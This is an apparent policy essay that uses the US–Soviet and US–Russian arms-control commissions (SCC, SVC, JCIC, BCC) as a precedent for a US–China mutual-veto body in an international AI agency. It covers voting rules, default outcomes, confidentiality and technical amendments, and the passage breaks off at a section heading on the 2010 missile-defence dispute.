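# US–Soviet Consultative Commissions and a US–China Mutual Veto in an AI Agency

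## The US–Soviet commissions and how a rule of joint agreement works

From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later the United States and Russia, used small joint commissions to carry out their nuclear arms treaties. Each government sent a delegation to a commission, and the two delegations met in private, normally in Geneva. They settled matters such as how to dismantle a surplus missile launcher and questioned each other about activities that looked like cheating. Neither delegation could commit the other, so every decision required both to agree.

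That arrangement is relevant to the design of an AI agency, meaning an international body that would set, check or enforce limits on advanced AI. The question is whether such an agency should have at its core a body that needs both US and Chinese agreement to act. Under a joint-agreement rule, or two-key rule, a body of two parties acts only when both consent. Each party therefore has a mutual veto, the power to stop a joint decision. The US–Soviet commissions are a useful precedent because two rivals worked under this rule, with interruptions, for about half a century, on weapons that each regarded as vital to its survival.

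### The treaties and why they needed a standing body

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements from the first round, SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, it allowed each country two sites, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles at each; a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The Interim Agreement limited the number of launchers for offensive missiles for five years. Shortly before it expired in 1977, both governments announced that they would continue to observe it, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. They signed a fuller successor, SALT II, in 1979, but it never came into force.

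Later treaties made deeper cuts. In the INF Treaty of 1987, the two sides gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, cut the number of warheads on long-range missiles and bombers by close to half, according to *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019). New START, signed in 2010, capped each side at 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

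Treaties like these needed a permanent body, rather than meetings between diplomats as problems arose, because the negotiators expected problems to arise regularly. According to the CIA's *Standing Consultative Commission (SCC)* (1976), the idea of continuing consultation came up in the first session of SALT, years before there was a treaty to administer.

Podvig and Woolf trace many of the early disputes over compliance to vague or ambiguous treaty language. Sometimes the drafters knowingly left a term to be defined later. Under SALT II, the two sides were to work out in their commission which future aircraft would count as "heavy bombers". Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner (the head of one side's delegation), told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979 that this task had already run into difficulty within the US government, before anyone had raised it with the Soviets (*Briefing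 on SALT I Compliance*, 1979).

Weapons also changed faster than treaties. The ABM Treaty dealt with interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Its drafters recognized that missile defences might one day work on other physical principles, so they attached a statement committing the parties to discuss limits on such systems if they were built.

Privacy also helped protect intelligence sources. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and other sensors, which the treaties call "national technical means of verification". The ABM Treaty barred each party from interfering with the other's sensors and from deliberately hiding things from them. But a government that spotted something odd in a satellite photograph had good reason not to publish it, because the photograph would reveal how good its satellites were. In a private meeting, it could raise the question without publishing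 the photograph. Graybeal gave the example of a suspicion that the Soviets had tested the radar of the SA-5, an air-defence system, against ballistic missiles. He said that the American side had raised and clarified the matter without exposing its sources. He also thought privacy stopped outsiders from treating every ambiguity as a violation. Graybeal was defending a body he had helped to run, but the general point about intelligence sources does not depend on his word.

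There were four main commissions.

| Commission | Treaty | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing Consultative Commission (SCC) | ABM Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement; SALT II would have used it too | Founded December 1972, first session May 1973 | Lost its main treaty on 13 June 2002, when US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect |
| Special Verification Commission (SVC) | INF Treaty | Treaty in force 1 June 1988, first session that month | US withdrawal from the treaty, August 2019 |
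| Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC) | START | Treaty signed July 1991; commission at work by 1992, before the treaty came into force in 1994 | Treaty expired 5 December 2009 |
| Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) | New START | Treaty in force 5 February 2011 | Treaty expired February 2026 |

New START, in the last row, had a ten-year term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). In 2021 the two governments used their only option to extend it, adding five years.

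The last two commissions on the list are smaller. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, a short agreement on warhead numbers that New START replaced, had a Bilateral Implementation Commission. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and a 1990 protocol to it created a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which has the same name as New START's commission.

### Where the veto comes from

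The commissions' charters do not state the veto as a general rule. The six short articles of the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) contain no voting rule, and neither do the nine paragraphs of the *Standing Consultative Commission Regulations* (1973). The article of the *INF Treaty Text* (1987) that sets up the SVC also has none, nor does the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* as signed in 1991. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, describes the BCC's rules on sessions, agenda, confidentiality, costs and communications but does not mention voting.

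The SCC regulations explicitly require both commissioners' consent on one matter, the publication of the commission's proceedings. A general rule on how a commission's agreements take effect appears only in October 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up and START had grown to five parties. Under the U.S. State Department's *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, an annex to the JCIC protocol, an agreement takes effect on the date all the parties have consented to it.

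With only two parties, the charters didn't need to spell out a rule of joint agreement. A simple majority of *n* members is more than *n*/2 votes, so a two-member body needs both votes, which is the same as unanimity. The two rules differ only when a third member has a vote. Writing "by majority vote" into every one of these charters would therefore have changed nothing.

The wording of the treaties supports this. Under Article XIII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (the ABM Treaty, 1972), "the Parties" consider questions and agree on procedures "within the framework of" the SCC. The commission was more a forum for the two governments than a body that could make its own decisions. It produced documents signed by both sides, and the signers had limited discretion. The CIA paper describes the SCC as working from instructions that the president had approved.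 Presumably the Soviet commissioner was at least as constrained. A commissioner's refusal was therefore a government's refusal, and replacing a stubborn commissioner would not have changed it.

The drafters also gave the commissions no way to break a tie. Neither commission had a neutral chair. The two SCC commissioners took turns presiding, and in the JCIC, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the side hosting the meeting at its mission would in practice preside. The chair had no casting vote, and there was no court or arbitrator to settle disagreements. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) notes that the SCC could not impose sanctions. The commissions had no common budget, and each side paid for its own participation.

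The commissions had no inspectors either. The SCC's treaties relied on national technical means alone. The INF Treaty introduced on-site inspections, but it gave each party the right to conduct them. Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of a missile plant in Magna, Utah, American inspectors could monitor those of a plant in Votkinsk, Russia, and each team reported to its own government. Each government analysed the evidence and decided for itself whether the other was complying. Podvig and Woolf contrast this with many multilateral conventions, which have an autonomous organisation to collect data, adjudicate disputes and enforce the rules.

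Some of these weaknesses were probably unavoidable if there was to be a commission at all, since it is hard to imagine either government in 1972 giving a third party the deciding vote on its nuclear forces. Podvig and Woolf think the consultative approach has worked well over the years, but that it depends on political leaders who want a solution. When they do not, there is no further step inside the commission. The dispute moves to ordinary diplomacy or to the heads of government, and in the extreme case one side leaves the treaty.

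### What there is to veto

A veto matters only when there is a decision to block, and much of the commissions' work involved no decision. Under Article XIII of the ABM Treaty, the parties were to "consider" questions about compliance but to "agree upon" procedures and dates for destroying surplus equipment. A dismantling procedure therefore needed both signatures, but either commissioner could call a session of the SCC and raise a suspicion. The other side could give a poor answer but could not block the question.

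Fifteen years later, the INF Treaty used a stronger verb, and the parties were to meet in the SVC to "resolve" compliance questions. New START combines the two kinds of power. According to the U.S. State Department's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), the BCC could resolve compliance questions and agree on measures to make the treaty work better, but it could only discuss the features that distinguish certain other missiles, such as missile-defence interceptors, from the offensive missiles under the treaty. A mandate limited to discussion lets the parties keep raising a sensitive subject without giving the commission power to decide it.

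The word "resolve" adds only a commitment to look for an answer together. Because the parties do the resolving themselves, neither can impose an answer on the other. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the SVC over a Russian cruise missile. It was the commission's first session since 2003, as Tabirian (2016) reported in *INF Special Verification Commission Session Held This Week*. Both sides aired their complaints and made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

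### The default outcome

When two parties fail to agree, something still happens. That something is the default outcome, and a mutual veto protects whoever prefers it.

Suppose one side deploys a new long-range weapon for non-nuclear warheads and maintains that New START does not cover it. The other side disagrees and takes the question to the BCC. According to the US government's analysis, the deploying side must then try to settle the matter there, but it need not delay deployment in the meantime. The weapon therefore stays in the field by default. The deploying side can reject every compromise, so the objecting side gains nothing from having a formally equal veto. American negotiators had said during the talks that they would not regard future non-nuclear systems of this sort as covered, so the default seems to have suited the United States.

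The treaty also applies the same decision rule with the opposite default. Apart from certain aggregate totals, neither side may publish the data it has received about the other's forces until both agree in the BCC to release them. If they don't agree, the data stay secret, so the veto protects the side that wants secrecy.

The drafters of an AI agency would face this choice over, for example, very large training runs. A charter requiring both governments' consent would produce very different agencies depending on whether that consent is needed to halt a run or to start one. If both must agree to halt a run, either government can keep it going, whereas requiring both to approve a run before it starts lets either one block it.

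### A veto over joint decisions is not a veto over governments

In the second version of that AI rule, one government's refusal does restrain the other, but only because the refusal leaves in place a prohibition that the other accepted when it joined. The mutual veto itself gives neither government the power to stop the other from acting alone.

The Senate committee came across this distinction in 1979. The SCC's regulations allowed the commission to make its proceedings public only with the express consent of both commissioners. Senator Frank Church, who was chairing, questioned this because Graybeal had just said that the United States could publish if it judged this to be in its interest. Graybeal confirmed the text but said it had been made clear during the negotiations that the commission "does not have a veto power over either government". This is one participant's memory of the negotiating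 record, and he added that the issue had never come up in practice. We do not know how Moscow would have reacted if Washington had published.

The ABM Treaty clearly allowed either party to withdraw on six months' notice if it decided for itself that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave that notice on 13 December 2001. Russia's president called the decision a mistake, but withdrawal did not require the SCC's agreement, and the treaty ended the following June.

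## Writing the charter: what one side can do alone and what needs both

A mutual veto applies only to joint decisions, so a charter has to settle which acts are joint and which each government can take alone. The SCC's founders did this in three documents, which the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later printed on three pages. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty listed the commission's tasks. A memorandum of 21 December 1972 created the commission and fixed how often it would meet, and the regulations of 30 May 1973 set the rules for its meetings.

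According to the CIA, a joint working group from the two SALT delegations negotiated the memorandum in a month and finished the regulations in nine days the following May. Graybeal, who soon became the first US commissioner, co-chaired the group.

Using three documents made some rules easier to change than others. The governments could change the list of tasks only by amending the treaty, but the two commissioners could amend the regulations themselves by signing a new text. They had made no changes to the regulations by 1979.

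### The SCC's tasks

Of the seven tasks in Article XIII, only setting the dismantling procedures requires the two sides to agree. For five others, they need to "consider" compliance questions, unintended interference with the other side's satellites and sensors, changes in the strategic situation, proposals to improve the treaty, and proposals for further limits on strategic arms.

For the remaining task, each party was to provide "on a voluntary basis" whatever information it considered necessary to give the other confidence that it was complying. The party under suspicion therefore chose what to hand over. The other commissioner could ask for more but had no right to it under the clause.

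The list is broad for a body with so little power. Robert Buchheim, the US commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that this was useful in itself. The ABM Treaty had no end date, so the two governments would always have somewhere to discuss strategic weapons, including weapons that no agreement yet covered.

The memorandum also extended the commission's work to a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. The drafters of SALT II later assigned their treaty to the SCC too, citing the memorandum and listing new tasks instead of relying on Article XIII. The commission was easier to reuse because it had been founded in a separate document.

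### Delegations, meetings and records

Under the memorandum, each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many staff as it thought necessary. Neither had any say in the other's choices. The Americans appointed a civilian commissioner with a brigadier general as his deputy. The Soviets appointed General G. I. Ustinov as commissioner and Viktor Karpov, a diplomat, as deputy. The American delegation included a senior intelligence officer, who advised the commissioner on protecting sources.

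The commission had to hold at least two sessions a year, on dates both commissioners accepted. Either commissioner could call an extra session, which was to open "as soon as possible, following reasonable notice". The CIA lists eight sessions between May 1973 and May 1976. The shortest lasted just over two weeks and the longest eleven weeks.

The United States used its right to an extra session in early 1975 because it wanted to start discussing suspected violations. Graybeal said the Soviets agreed without serious difficulty. Their willingness helped, because the memorandum set no deadline for a reply and did not define "reasonable notice".

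The commissioners were to tell each other in advance, when possible, what they planned to discuss, but either could raise any matter within the commission's competence at the meeting itself. Each could invite any experts he liked, and could write or speak to the other between sessions.

Under the regulations on working groups and records, by contrast, the commission itself had to act. It could set up groups to prepare specific matters. It could also, "if necessary", record the results of a discussion in two copies, each in English and Russian, with both languages equally authentic. The delegations therefore had to make the texts match as well as agree on the substance.

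In one example from the declassified American minutes, *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission* (1974), Karpov telephoned Graybeal at 10.30 p.m. on 18 June 1974 to say that word had come from Moscow. Half an hour later, at the Soviet mission in Geneva, Ustinov read out a proposed sentence on which shipyards could dismantle old missile submarines. Graybeal accepted it with a small addition. Ustinov then said he had instructions to initial the full set of dismantling procedures, so that they could be signed at the coming summit. Karpov had noticed that the American draft lacked signature blocks for the commissioners, and he asked whether Washington had ordered their removal. Washington had not, and the blocks were put back.

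Staff from both sides began comparing the English and Russian versions at 1.45 a.m., and the commissioners initialled them at a meeting that opened half an hour later. The commissioners evidently had some discretion, since Graybeal changed the wording on the spot and Ustinov accepted the change. But one sentence about shipyards had held up the document until Moscow approved it.

### What later drafters tightened

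START's negotiators had learned from the INF Treaty's commission where a reluctant side could stall. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, they wrote several of the JCIC's rules in response.

The JCIC protocol kept either party's right to call a session and added a 14-day deadline for the other party to reply. The reply had to name the head of that party's delegation and give a date and place. The original text set no deadline for the session itself, which was to follow as soon as possible. A later version, adapted for START's enlarged membership, set a limit of 30 days after the date first proposed.

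The JCIC protocol also required the parties to meet however few questions were on the agenda, because the Soviets had resisted holding a session of the INF commission on just one question, the cost of carrying out arms control. A rule carried over from the INF commission let the parties meet without the commissioner or his deputy, so neither side could use an official's absence to justify delay.

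The JCIC's main innovation was a special session for urgent concerns about compliance. The other side had seven days to answer a request and could postpone the opening by no more than ten days. The drafters limited the session to 30 days to keep either side from stalling through prolonged discussion. If Washington had asked on 1 March for a special session on 15 March, Moscow would have had to reply by 8 March, and the session would have had to open by 25 March and close by late April.

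These deadlines suited missiles, which take a long time to build and deploy. They would probably be too long for some questions about AI. A training run already under way, for example, might finish before a US–China commission met to discuss it.

The deadlines sped up only the discussion. The side that called a special session could propose a visit to the suspect site, which the protocol called a "visit with special right of access". Despite the name, the other side could refuse. If it agreed, the two sides still had to settle the procedures for that visit.

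An SCC commissioner could submit a new matter in the middle of a meeting. The later *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* was stricter on this point. Each party could put questions on the agenda until the session opened. If a party raised a new question after that, the commission would take it up in the same session only if both parties agreed. The change is reasonable, because a delegation without the right experts can't give a useful answer, and the delay lasts only until the next session.

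START's commission could also begin work before the treaty came into force. The parties applied the commission's rules provisionally from the day of signature, for 12 months at first. They could extend this period by agreement, and either could end it by notifying the other. Similarly, the rules for New START's commission, the BCC, applied from the day the presidents signed the treaty in April 2010.

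Part Six of the New START Protocol otherwise follows the JCIC's rules closely. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the BCC had to meet if either party asked, and either could put any question within the commission's authority on the agenda. The BCC also had to meet twice a year unless both parties agreed otherwise, so neither could formally cancel a regular session alone. However, no such clause can make an unwilling party attend, as Russia's refusal to convene the BCC in 2022 showed.

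### One key to enter, two keys to decide

The table below sorts the main acts by whose consent they needed. The rules are the SCC's unless the table names another commission or treaty.

| Subject | One side alone | Both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Delegations | Choose its own commissioner, deputy, advisers and experts | Set up a joint working group |
| Meetings | Call an extra session | Fix the dates of regular sessions; meet outside Geneva; under New START, skip a regular session |
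| Agenda | Add any item within the commission's competence | In the JCIC, discuss a question raised after the session opened |
| Information | Volunteer information; write to the other commissioner; report home | Enter results in a joint record |
| Suspect sites | Under START, propose a special visit | Under START, carry out the visit |
| Rules | Propose a procedure or an amendment | Adopt a procedure; amend the regulations |
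| Publicity | Under New START, publish data about its own forces | Publish the SCC's proceedings; keep a written JCIC or BCC agreement secret |
| The treaty | Withdraw on notice | Amend it |

Either commissioner could call a session, but any decision needed the agreement of both. Each rule protected against a different abuse. If a session had required both commissioners' consent, a government with something to hide could have prevented the other from even asking about it. Requiring both signatures to adopt a procedure stopped either government from rewriting the other's obligations on its own.

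The drawback of easy access to the agenda is that the accused side can use it too. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the two governments' complaints took up roughly equal amounts of time. When Soviet activities became too prominent, he said, the Soviets made sure the Americans had something to defend too. Graybeal thought the Soviets had complained about the condition of some long-disused American missile launchers partly to balance the American complaints. This wasted some effort, but compliance questions took only a small fraction of the SCC's time, so the drawback seems minor compared with the risk of being unable to raise a suspicion at all.

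Commissioners acted on instructions from their governments, so "one side alone" meant one government. In Washington, an interagency group studied each suspicion and set out the options, and the president decided whether to raise it.

A charter can also split a single subject, leaving part of it to each side alone and requiring both to agree on the rest. Under New START, the two sides exchanged some telemetry, the data that a missile radios back during a test flight. Each year they had to agree in the Bilateral Consultative Commission on how many launches to cover, up to five each. Each side then chose which of its own launches to report on. The commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) set the number at one each. This split kept the exchange equal without giving either side a say in which of the other's tests it would see.

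### The dispute over privacy

The eighth of the SCC's nine regulations was the most contested. It required both commissioners to consent to publication, so secrecy was the default and either side could preserve it.

The delegations took confidentiality seriously. According to the minutes in *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission*, after the late-night meeting of June 1974 they agreed on press releases that left out the procedures they had just initialled. Graybeal said his side would tell the press how long the two meetings had lasted but not what time they took place, so that the odd hours would not start speculation.

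Buchheim defended the rule before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1979. He said privacy had made the exchanges "rather candid and direct" by international standards. He added that the SCC was in effect a permanent negotiation, and that governments normally negotiate in private. The word "cheating" came up inside the commission. In his experience, the Soviets tolerated almost any form of address there but reacted badly to the same accusation in public. He admitted that the rule went against the American preference for openness and that he had no complete answer for people who disliked it.

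Graybeal also wanted privacy while an issue was under discussion. But he disagreed with Buchheim about what should happen afterwards, saying that the results "warrant a second look" to see whether they should be made public. The regulation's text partly supports his view that it did not bind the governments, since it limits what "the Commission" may publish and does not mention them. Still, if either government could publish whatever it liked, requiring both commissioners' consent would achieve very little.

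Before the special session of early 1975, American newspapers and magazines ran stories about the alleged Soviet violations that the commission was about to discuss. The Soviets complained, especially about stories that seemed to have official backing. In February 1978, the US government itself released a paper on compliance with the SALT I agreements. The Soviets objected the following month. The Americans replied that they had to keep the public informed, and by July 1979 the Soviets had not formally raised the matter again.

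That month the State Department published another account, which summarized what each side had told the other about each dispute. Moscow protested against disclosure but kept attending. Washington published its own version of events but did not publish the joint documents. The 1974 dismantling procedures were still secret in 1979, at the Soviets' request. This evidence comes from one period, when both governments wanted SALT to continue, and a disclosure in a worse year might have gone differently.

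Secrecy also made it harder to answer critics. Four days before the 1979 hearing, the columnist Jack Anderson claimed in the *Washington Post* that the Soviets had exceeded their limit on submarine missile launchers. The officials rebutted him in a closed session, and parts of their answer are missing from the declassified transcript. Senator Edmund Muskie said that people heard specific charges from critics but only general assurances from the government, and were more inclined to believe the charges.

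The drafters of START changed the default for written agreements. The JCIC's discussions remained confidential unless both sides agreed to open them, but its written agreements were public unless both sides agreed to keep them secret. The BCC worked the same way, according to the U.S. State Department. A government that wanted to keep an agreement secret now needed the other's consent, whereas under the SCC's rule it could block publication alone. This openness was visible in February 2013, when the heads of the two delegations posed for a photograph while signing that year's telemetry decision, as shown in *Fifth Session of the Bilateral Consultative Commission Under the New START Treaty* (2013).

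This later rule seems the better one to copy. It gives negotiators the privacy that Buchheim valued, and it lets outsiders read what they agreed. The parties can still withhold a sensitive text if both agree.

### What Congress learned

Regulation 8 left each government free to inform its own institutions. The US executive branch sent a record of every understanding reached in the SCC to the foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees in each house of Congress.

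The committees generally learned of agreements after they had taken effect. Kissinger and Gromyko, the two foreign ministers, signed the first dismantling procedures on 3 July 1974, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee received them on 23 August. A further set was signed on 28 October 1976 and reached the committee on 27 December.

The committees did not receive the SCC's minutes. Senator John Glenn had believed that these went to the Intelligence Committee, but a CIA official corrected him. Congress also did not see the minutes of the interagency group that weighed which suspicions to raise. The intelligence committees received monitoring reports, so they might know of a suspicious activity, but there was no procedure for telling them when the administration had considered raising it and decided not to.

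Glenn thought this gap mattered because an administration that had spent so much effort selling SALT II to the country would be reluctant to report early violations of it. Graybeal disagreed. He thought that leaving a question unresolved would harm the treaty more than raising it promptly. He might be right about what a sensible administration would do, but Glenn's point was that Congress had no way to check. Graybeal himself suggested considering when and how committees should be involved.

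The Senate later secured part of this for itself when it approved New START with conditions that bound the president. One condition, printed in the Congressional Record (2010), required the president to consult the Senate after determining that Russia was violating the treaty in a way that threatened US national security. This required nothing from Moscow because it governed only the president's duties to the Senate. It left a gap that Glenn would have recognized, since the duty to consult began only once the president had made that determination.

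## Changing technical rules without a new treaty

Under the ABM Treaty, each side had to dismantle surplus equipment "under agreed procedures", but the treaty did not contain the procedures. The two sides still had to work out details such as which parts of a launcher to destroy. Later treaties also needed rules on what inspectors could carry, and those rules had to change as missiles and instruments changed. If every revision had required a new treaty, the US Senate would have had to vote on technical details such as the specifications of radiation detectors.

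The two governments therefore let their commissions make technical changes without ratification. These changes alter a treaty's procedures but not its substantive rights or duties.

### From treaty text to working procedure

A rule for inspecting the Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile, shows how this worked. New START inspectors could view the front of a missile to check how many warheads it carried. The Americans first put a cover over this section, presumably to hide design details, so the Russians needed assurance that the cover sat the same way every time.

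The two delegations solved this largely by settling on a measurement. They did so in February 2014, in the fifth agreement of the series that began with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012). Their standard was a demonstration the United States had held at its Kings Bay submarine base in 2005. At each inspection, American staff would twice measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor in front of the inspectors, who would average the results. For one type of cover, the average had to be between 20 and 26 centimetres.

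One side first proposed an agreement like this. Experts from both delegations then drafted it in both languages, in a working group if necessary, and the two commissioners signed it. The BCC's first eight agreements took effect on signature. Seven were to last as long as the treaty, and the other, which moved the dates of two data exchanges in 2018, expired once both sides had sent the data.

The commissions also had less formal options. In START's commission, the JCIC, the delegations could initial a "joint statement" instead of signing an agreement. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) sometimes recorded a shared interpretation of the treaty in a statement at a plenary meeting. For example, New START required the inspected side to copy a submarine missile's identification number "directly on" its launcher. In the BCC's *New START BCC Plenary Statements* (2013), the two sides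 accepted a sign on a stand or cone next to the launcher's hatch, a loose reading that did not affect either side's security.

### Where technical change stops

According to *New START ABA*, the US government's article-by-article analysis of New START, Article XV let the parties use the BCC to change the treaty's Protocol as long as the changes did "not affect substantive rights or obligations". Changes that did affect them required a formal amendment. Under the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, the START parties had accepted the same limit on changes to the rules of their own commission.

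Raising New START's cap of 1,550 warheads would have been a substantive change, while changing the date of a meeting was not. Some of the JCIC's work seems harder to classify. Judging by its title, Agreement 45 changed the total number of missile launchers at space launch facilities, which sounds more like altering a limit than adjusting a procedure.

The two governments decided together, by signing, whether a change was technical. A commissioner who thought a proposal affected a substantive right could refuse to sign, and the other side would then have to seek an amendment or drop the idea. But if both governments called a change technical, the treaty gave no court or other body the power to overrule them. The mutual veto therefore protected each government from the other, but it did not protect the US Senate from a president who agreed with Moscow.

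### The SCC's four protocols

The SCC had less freedom than its successors. Under the ABM Treaty, it could agree on dismantling procedures but could only consider amendments. Between 1973 and 1976, its delegations negotiated four protocols on carrying out the agreements it oversaw.

Kissinger and Gromyko signed the first two sets of procedures in Moscow on 3 July 1974, one for missile defences and one for offensive missiles. According to an official history printed by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, both covered the dismantling of weapons above the treaty limits. The Interim Agreement allowed each side to replace older launchers with launchers on modern submarines, and the second set also specified what a side had to do to an old launcher before a new one could take its place. At the start of each SCC session, the two sides exchanged the notifications that the procedures required.

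In 1974 the governments cut the number of missile-defence sites each side was allowed from two to one. Because this changed a central limit, they did it through a protocol to the ABM Treaty itself. That protocol also let each side move its site once. The Soviet Union could give up its defence of Moscow for one at a missile field, and the United States could do the reverse. On 28 October 1976 the commissioners themselves signed a supplementary protocol that set the procedures for such a move and for replacing missile-defence equipment.

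The fourth protocol was meant to speed up the urgent messages the two governments had promised each other in their 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war. The Americans raised the subject in early 1975, and the talks took several sessions. The committee's volume gives two dates for when the protocol took effect, September 1976 in the official history and 30 March 1977 in Buchheim's statement.

In 1979, Buchheim reported that the 1974 procedures for missile defences had never been amended. A treaty checked only from a distance, by satellites and other sensors, evidently needed few working rules, and those rules seldom needed changing.

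### The JCIC's record under START

START's technical rules needed far more updating because inspectors were to visit bases and measure missiles. The U.S. Defense Department lists JCIC agreements up to number 55. The text of number 56, signed in October 2009, appears in an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). The JCIC therefore reached at least 56 agreements in about 17 years, or roughly three a year.

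According to an index kept by FAS, an American research group, Agreement 2 corrected START's inspection protocol and database. The delegations reached it before the treaty came into force. Later agreements dealt with satellite receivers, the weight of inspectors' supplies and how to settle bills. Agreement 56 set out how American monitors would leave the missile plant at Votkinsk when START expired. Among other things, they had to hand back lodgings known as the Washington, Jefferson and Lincoln Buildings.

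The delegations also initialled at least 35 joint statements between December 1991 and July 2001, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements*. A separate series, recorded in the department's *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements (“S” Series)*, covered changes to the boundaries of inspected sites, beginning with a Russian missile base at Teykovo in May 1996. One session in mid-1997 produced 13 documents, most of them about the size of inspected sites, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

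Redrawing a base's boundary changed where inspectors could go, because with few exceptions they could look at anything inside it. The parties still treated this as a technical matter for the JCIC, which seems reasonable for one base at a time. A long series of such changes could have weakened the right to inspect, although there is no sign that this happened.

Two of the joint statements show how detailed they could be. The first, from April 1993, concerned the dummy missiles that both sides kept for training their crews. Inspectors had to be able to tell these from real missiles, so the delegations agreed to mark them with visible damage. A training Trident, for instance, had to have a hole at least 25 millimetres wide drilled through the casing of its first-stage motor into the inert propellant. A training Minuteman had to have a triangular notch at least 10 centimetres high in one of its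 nozzles.

The second dates from December 2000 and let Ukraine destroy its SS-24 missiles in two phases at a plant in Pavlograd. In the first phase, workers destroyed the launch canisters and most other parts of five to eight missiles during a single inspection. In the second, they destroyed the rocket motor cases after removing the propellant. An annex gave the dimensions of each part, and inspectors were to accept a measurement within 3 percent of the listed figure. A missile stopped counting under the treaty only when inspectors had confirmed both phases. The delegations had changed the sequence of work, but Ukraine still had to destroy the missiles.

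### A yearly decision: how many launches to share

Under New START, the two sides exchanged flight data, or telemetry, on an equal number of launches, up to five each, and had to agree on that number every year. According to *New START ABA*, they had to discuss the number in the BCC within the first 65 days of the year and then settle it.

Exchanges of launch data could not start until the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC) had agreed how much data to provide from each launch. The commissioners signed that agreement on 7 February 2012. The data would begin when the first-stage motor ignited and normally end with the command to release the section that dispenses the warheads. Data from the warheads were off limits. The BCC's published texts show that the commissioners also set the number of launches for 2012 on 7 February and took the next annual decision on 19 February 2013.

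| Step | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Launches eligible | 5 February to 31 December 2011 | 1 January to 31 December 2012 |
| Last day for the BCC discussion | 5 March | 6 March |
| Date of decision | 7 February | 19 February |
| Launches per side | One | One |
| Last day to hand over the data | 7 April | 20 April |

The last row follows from the treaty's Annex on Telemetric Information, published by the U.S. Defense Department. The two sides had to exchange their recordings simultaneously within 60 days of the BCC's decision, along with the information needed to interpret them. Each could also buy the other's playback equipment. In September 2012, the commissioners signed a list of the items on offer, including a keyboard, a mouse and two cables from the American side.

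The decision in every year from 2012 to 2019 was for one launch each. The rule favoured low numbers because the totals had to be equal and either side could refuse a higher number. If one side would accept up to four and the other only up to one, they could agree on at most one. The published decisions do not show which side, if either, wanted more.

The treaty gave no fallback number. The 60 days ran from the decision, so the natural reading is that without a decision, neither side owed the other any data that year. This default favored whichever government preferred not to share its test data.

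This would have been a modest loss for the United States. Defense Secretary Robert Gates had said that Washington did not need telemetry to monitor compliance with New START, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted. Even without a decision, each side might have picked up some of the other's data with its own sensors, because a government that intended to consider a launch for the exchange had to broadcast the data unencrypted. From 2022, Russia failed to convene BCC sessions, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), and the two sides lost the forum where they were supposed to make the decision.

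The commission could also change the timetable. In October 2015, the commissioners replaced the Protocol's 65-day deadline with a 120-day one. The next four decisions all came in April, after the old deadline and before the new one. The Senate had approved the original deadline in 2010 with the rest of the treaty, and two officials rewrote it in Geneva. This particular change is hard to object to because neither side gained or lost anything of substance.

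### Writing down what happens without agreement

The drafters left the default for telemetry to be inferred, but they wrote one down for warhead counts. START had a formula for deciding how many warheads to attribute to certain new missiles, and the JCIC had to agree whether the formula applied to a missile whose front section had a fundamentally new design. According to the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organization, until the JCIC agreed, however long that took, each such missile counted as carrying the largest number of warheads with which either side had flight-tested that type.

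Under New START, silence also counted as consent. Each side sent the other a list of the aircraft types that would carry its inspectors, and the list stood unless the other side objected within ten days. Later additions took effect after three months unless there was a disagreement. The BCC dealt with any objections. Under START, by contrast, the C-17 transport plane had its own numbered JCIC agreement.

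The parties still required explicit consent for equipment that could reveal more than it should. In 2012, they agreed that inspectors could use devices to detect tampering with the containers for their radiation detectors. Before first bringing in such a device, the inspecting side had to send the other side details of the make and model. The other side then had 30 days to consent or refuse, and had to explain a refusal. Having to give reasons makes idle obstruction more awkward, though it cannot force a government to agree.

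A charter for an AI agency could use all of these methods. Treating silence as consent suits routine updates, where the main danger is delay. Explicit consent is safer when a new instrument might expose secrets. An interim rule seems essential for anything that does not yet exist, because without one, the side that builds it first gains if the two sides fail to agree.

### The dispute over missile defence in 2010

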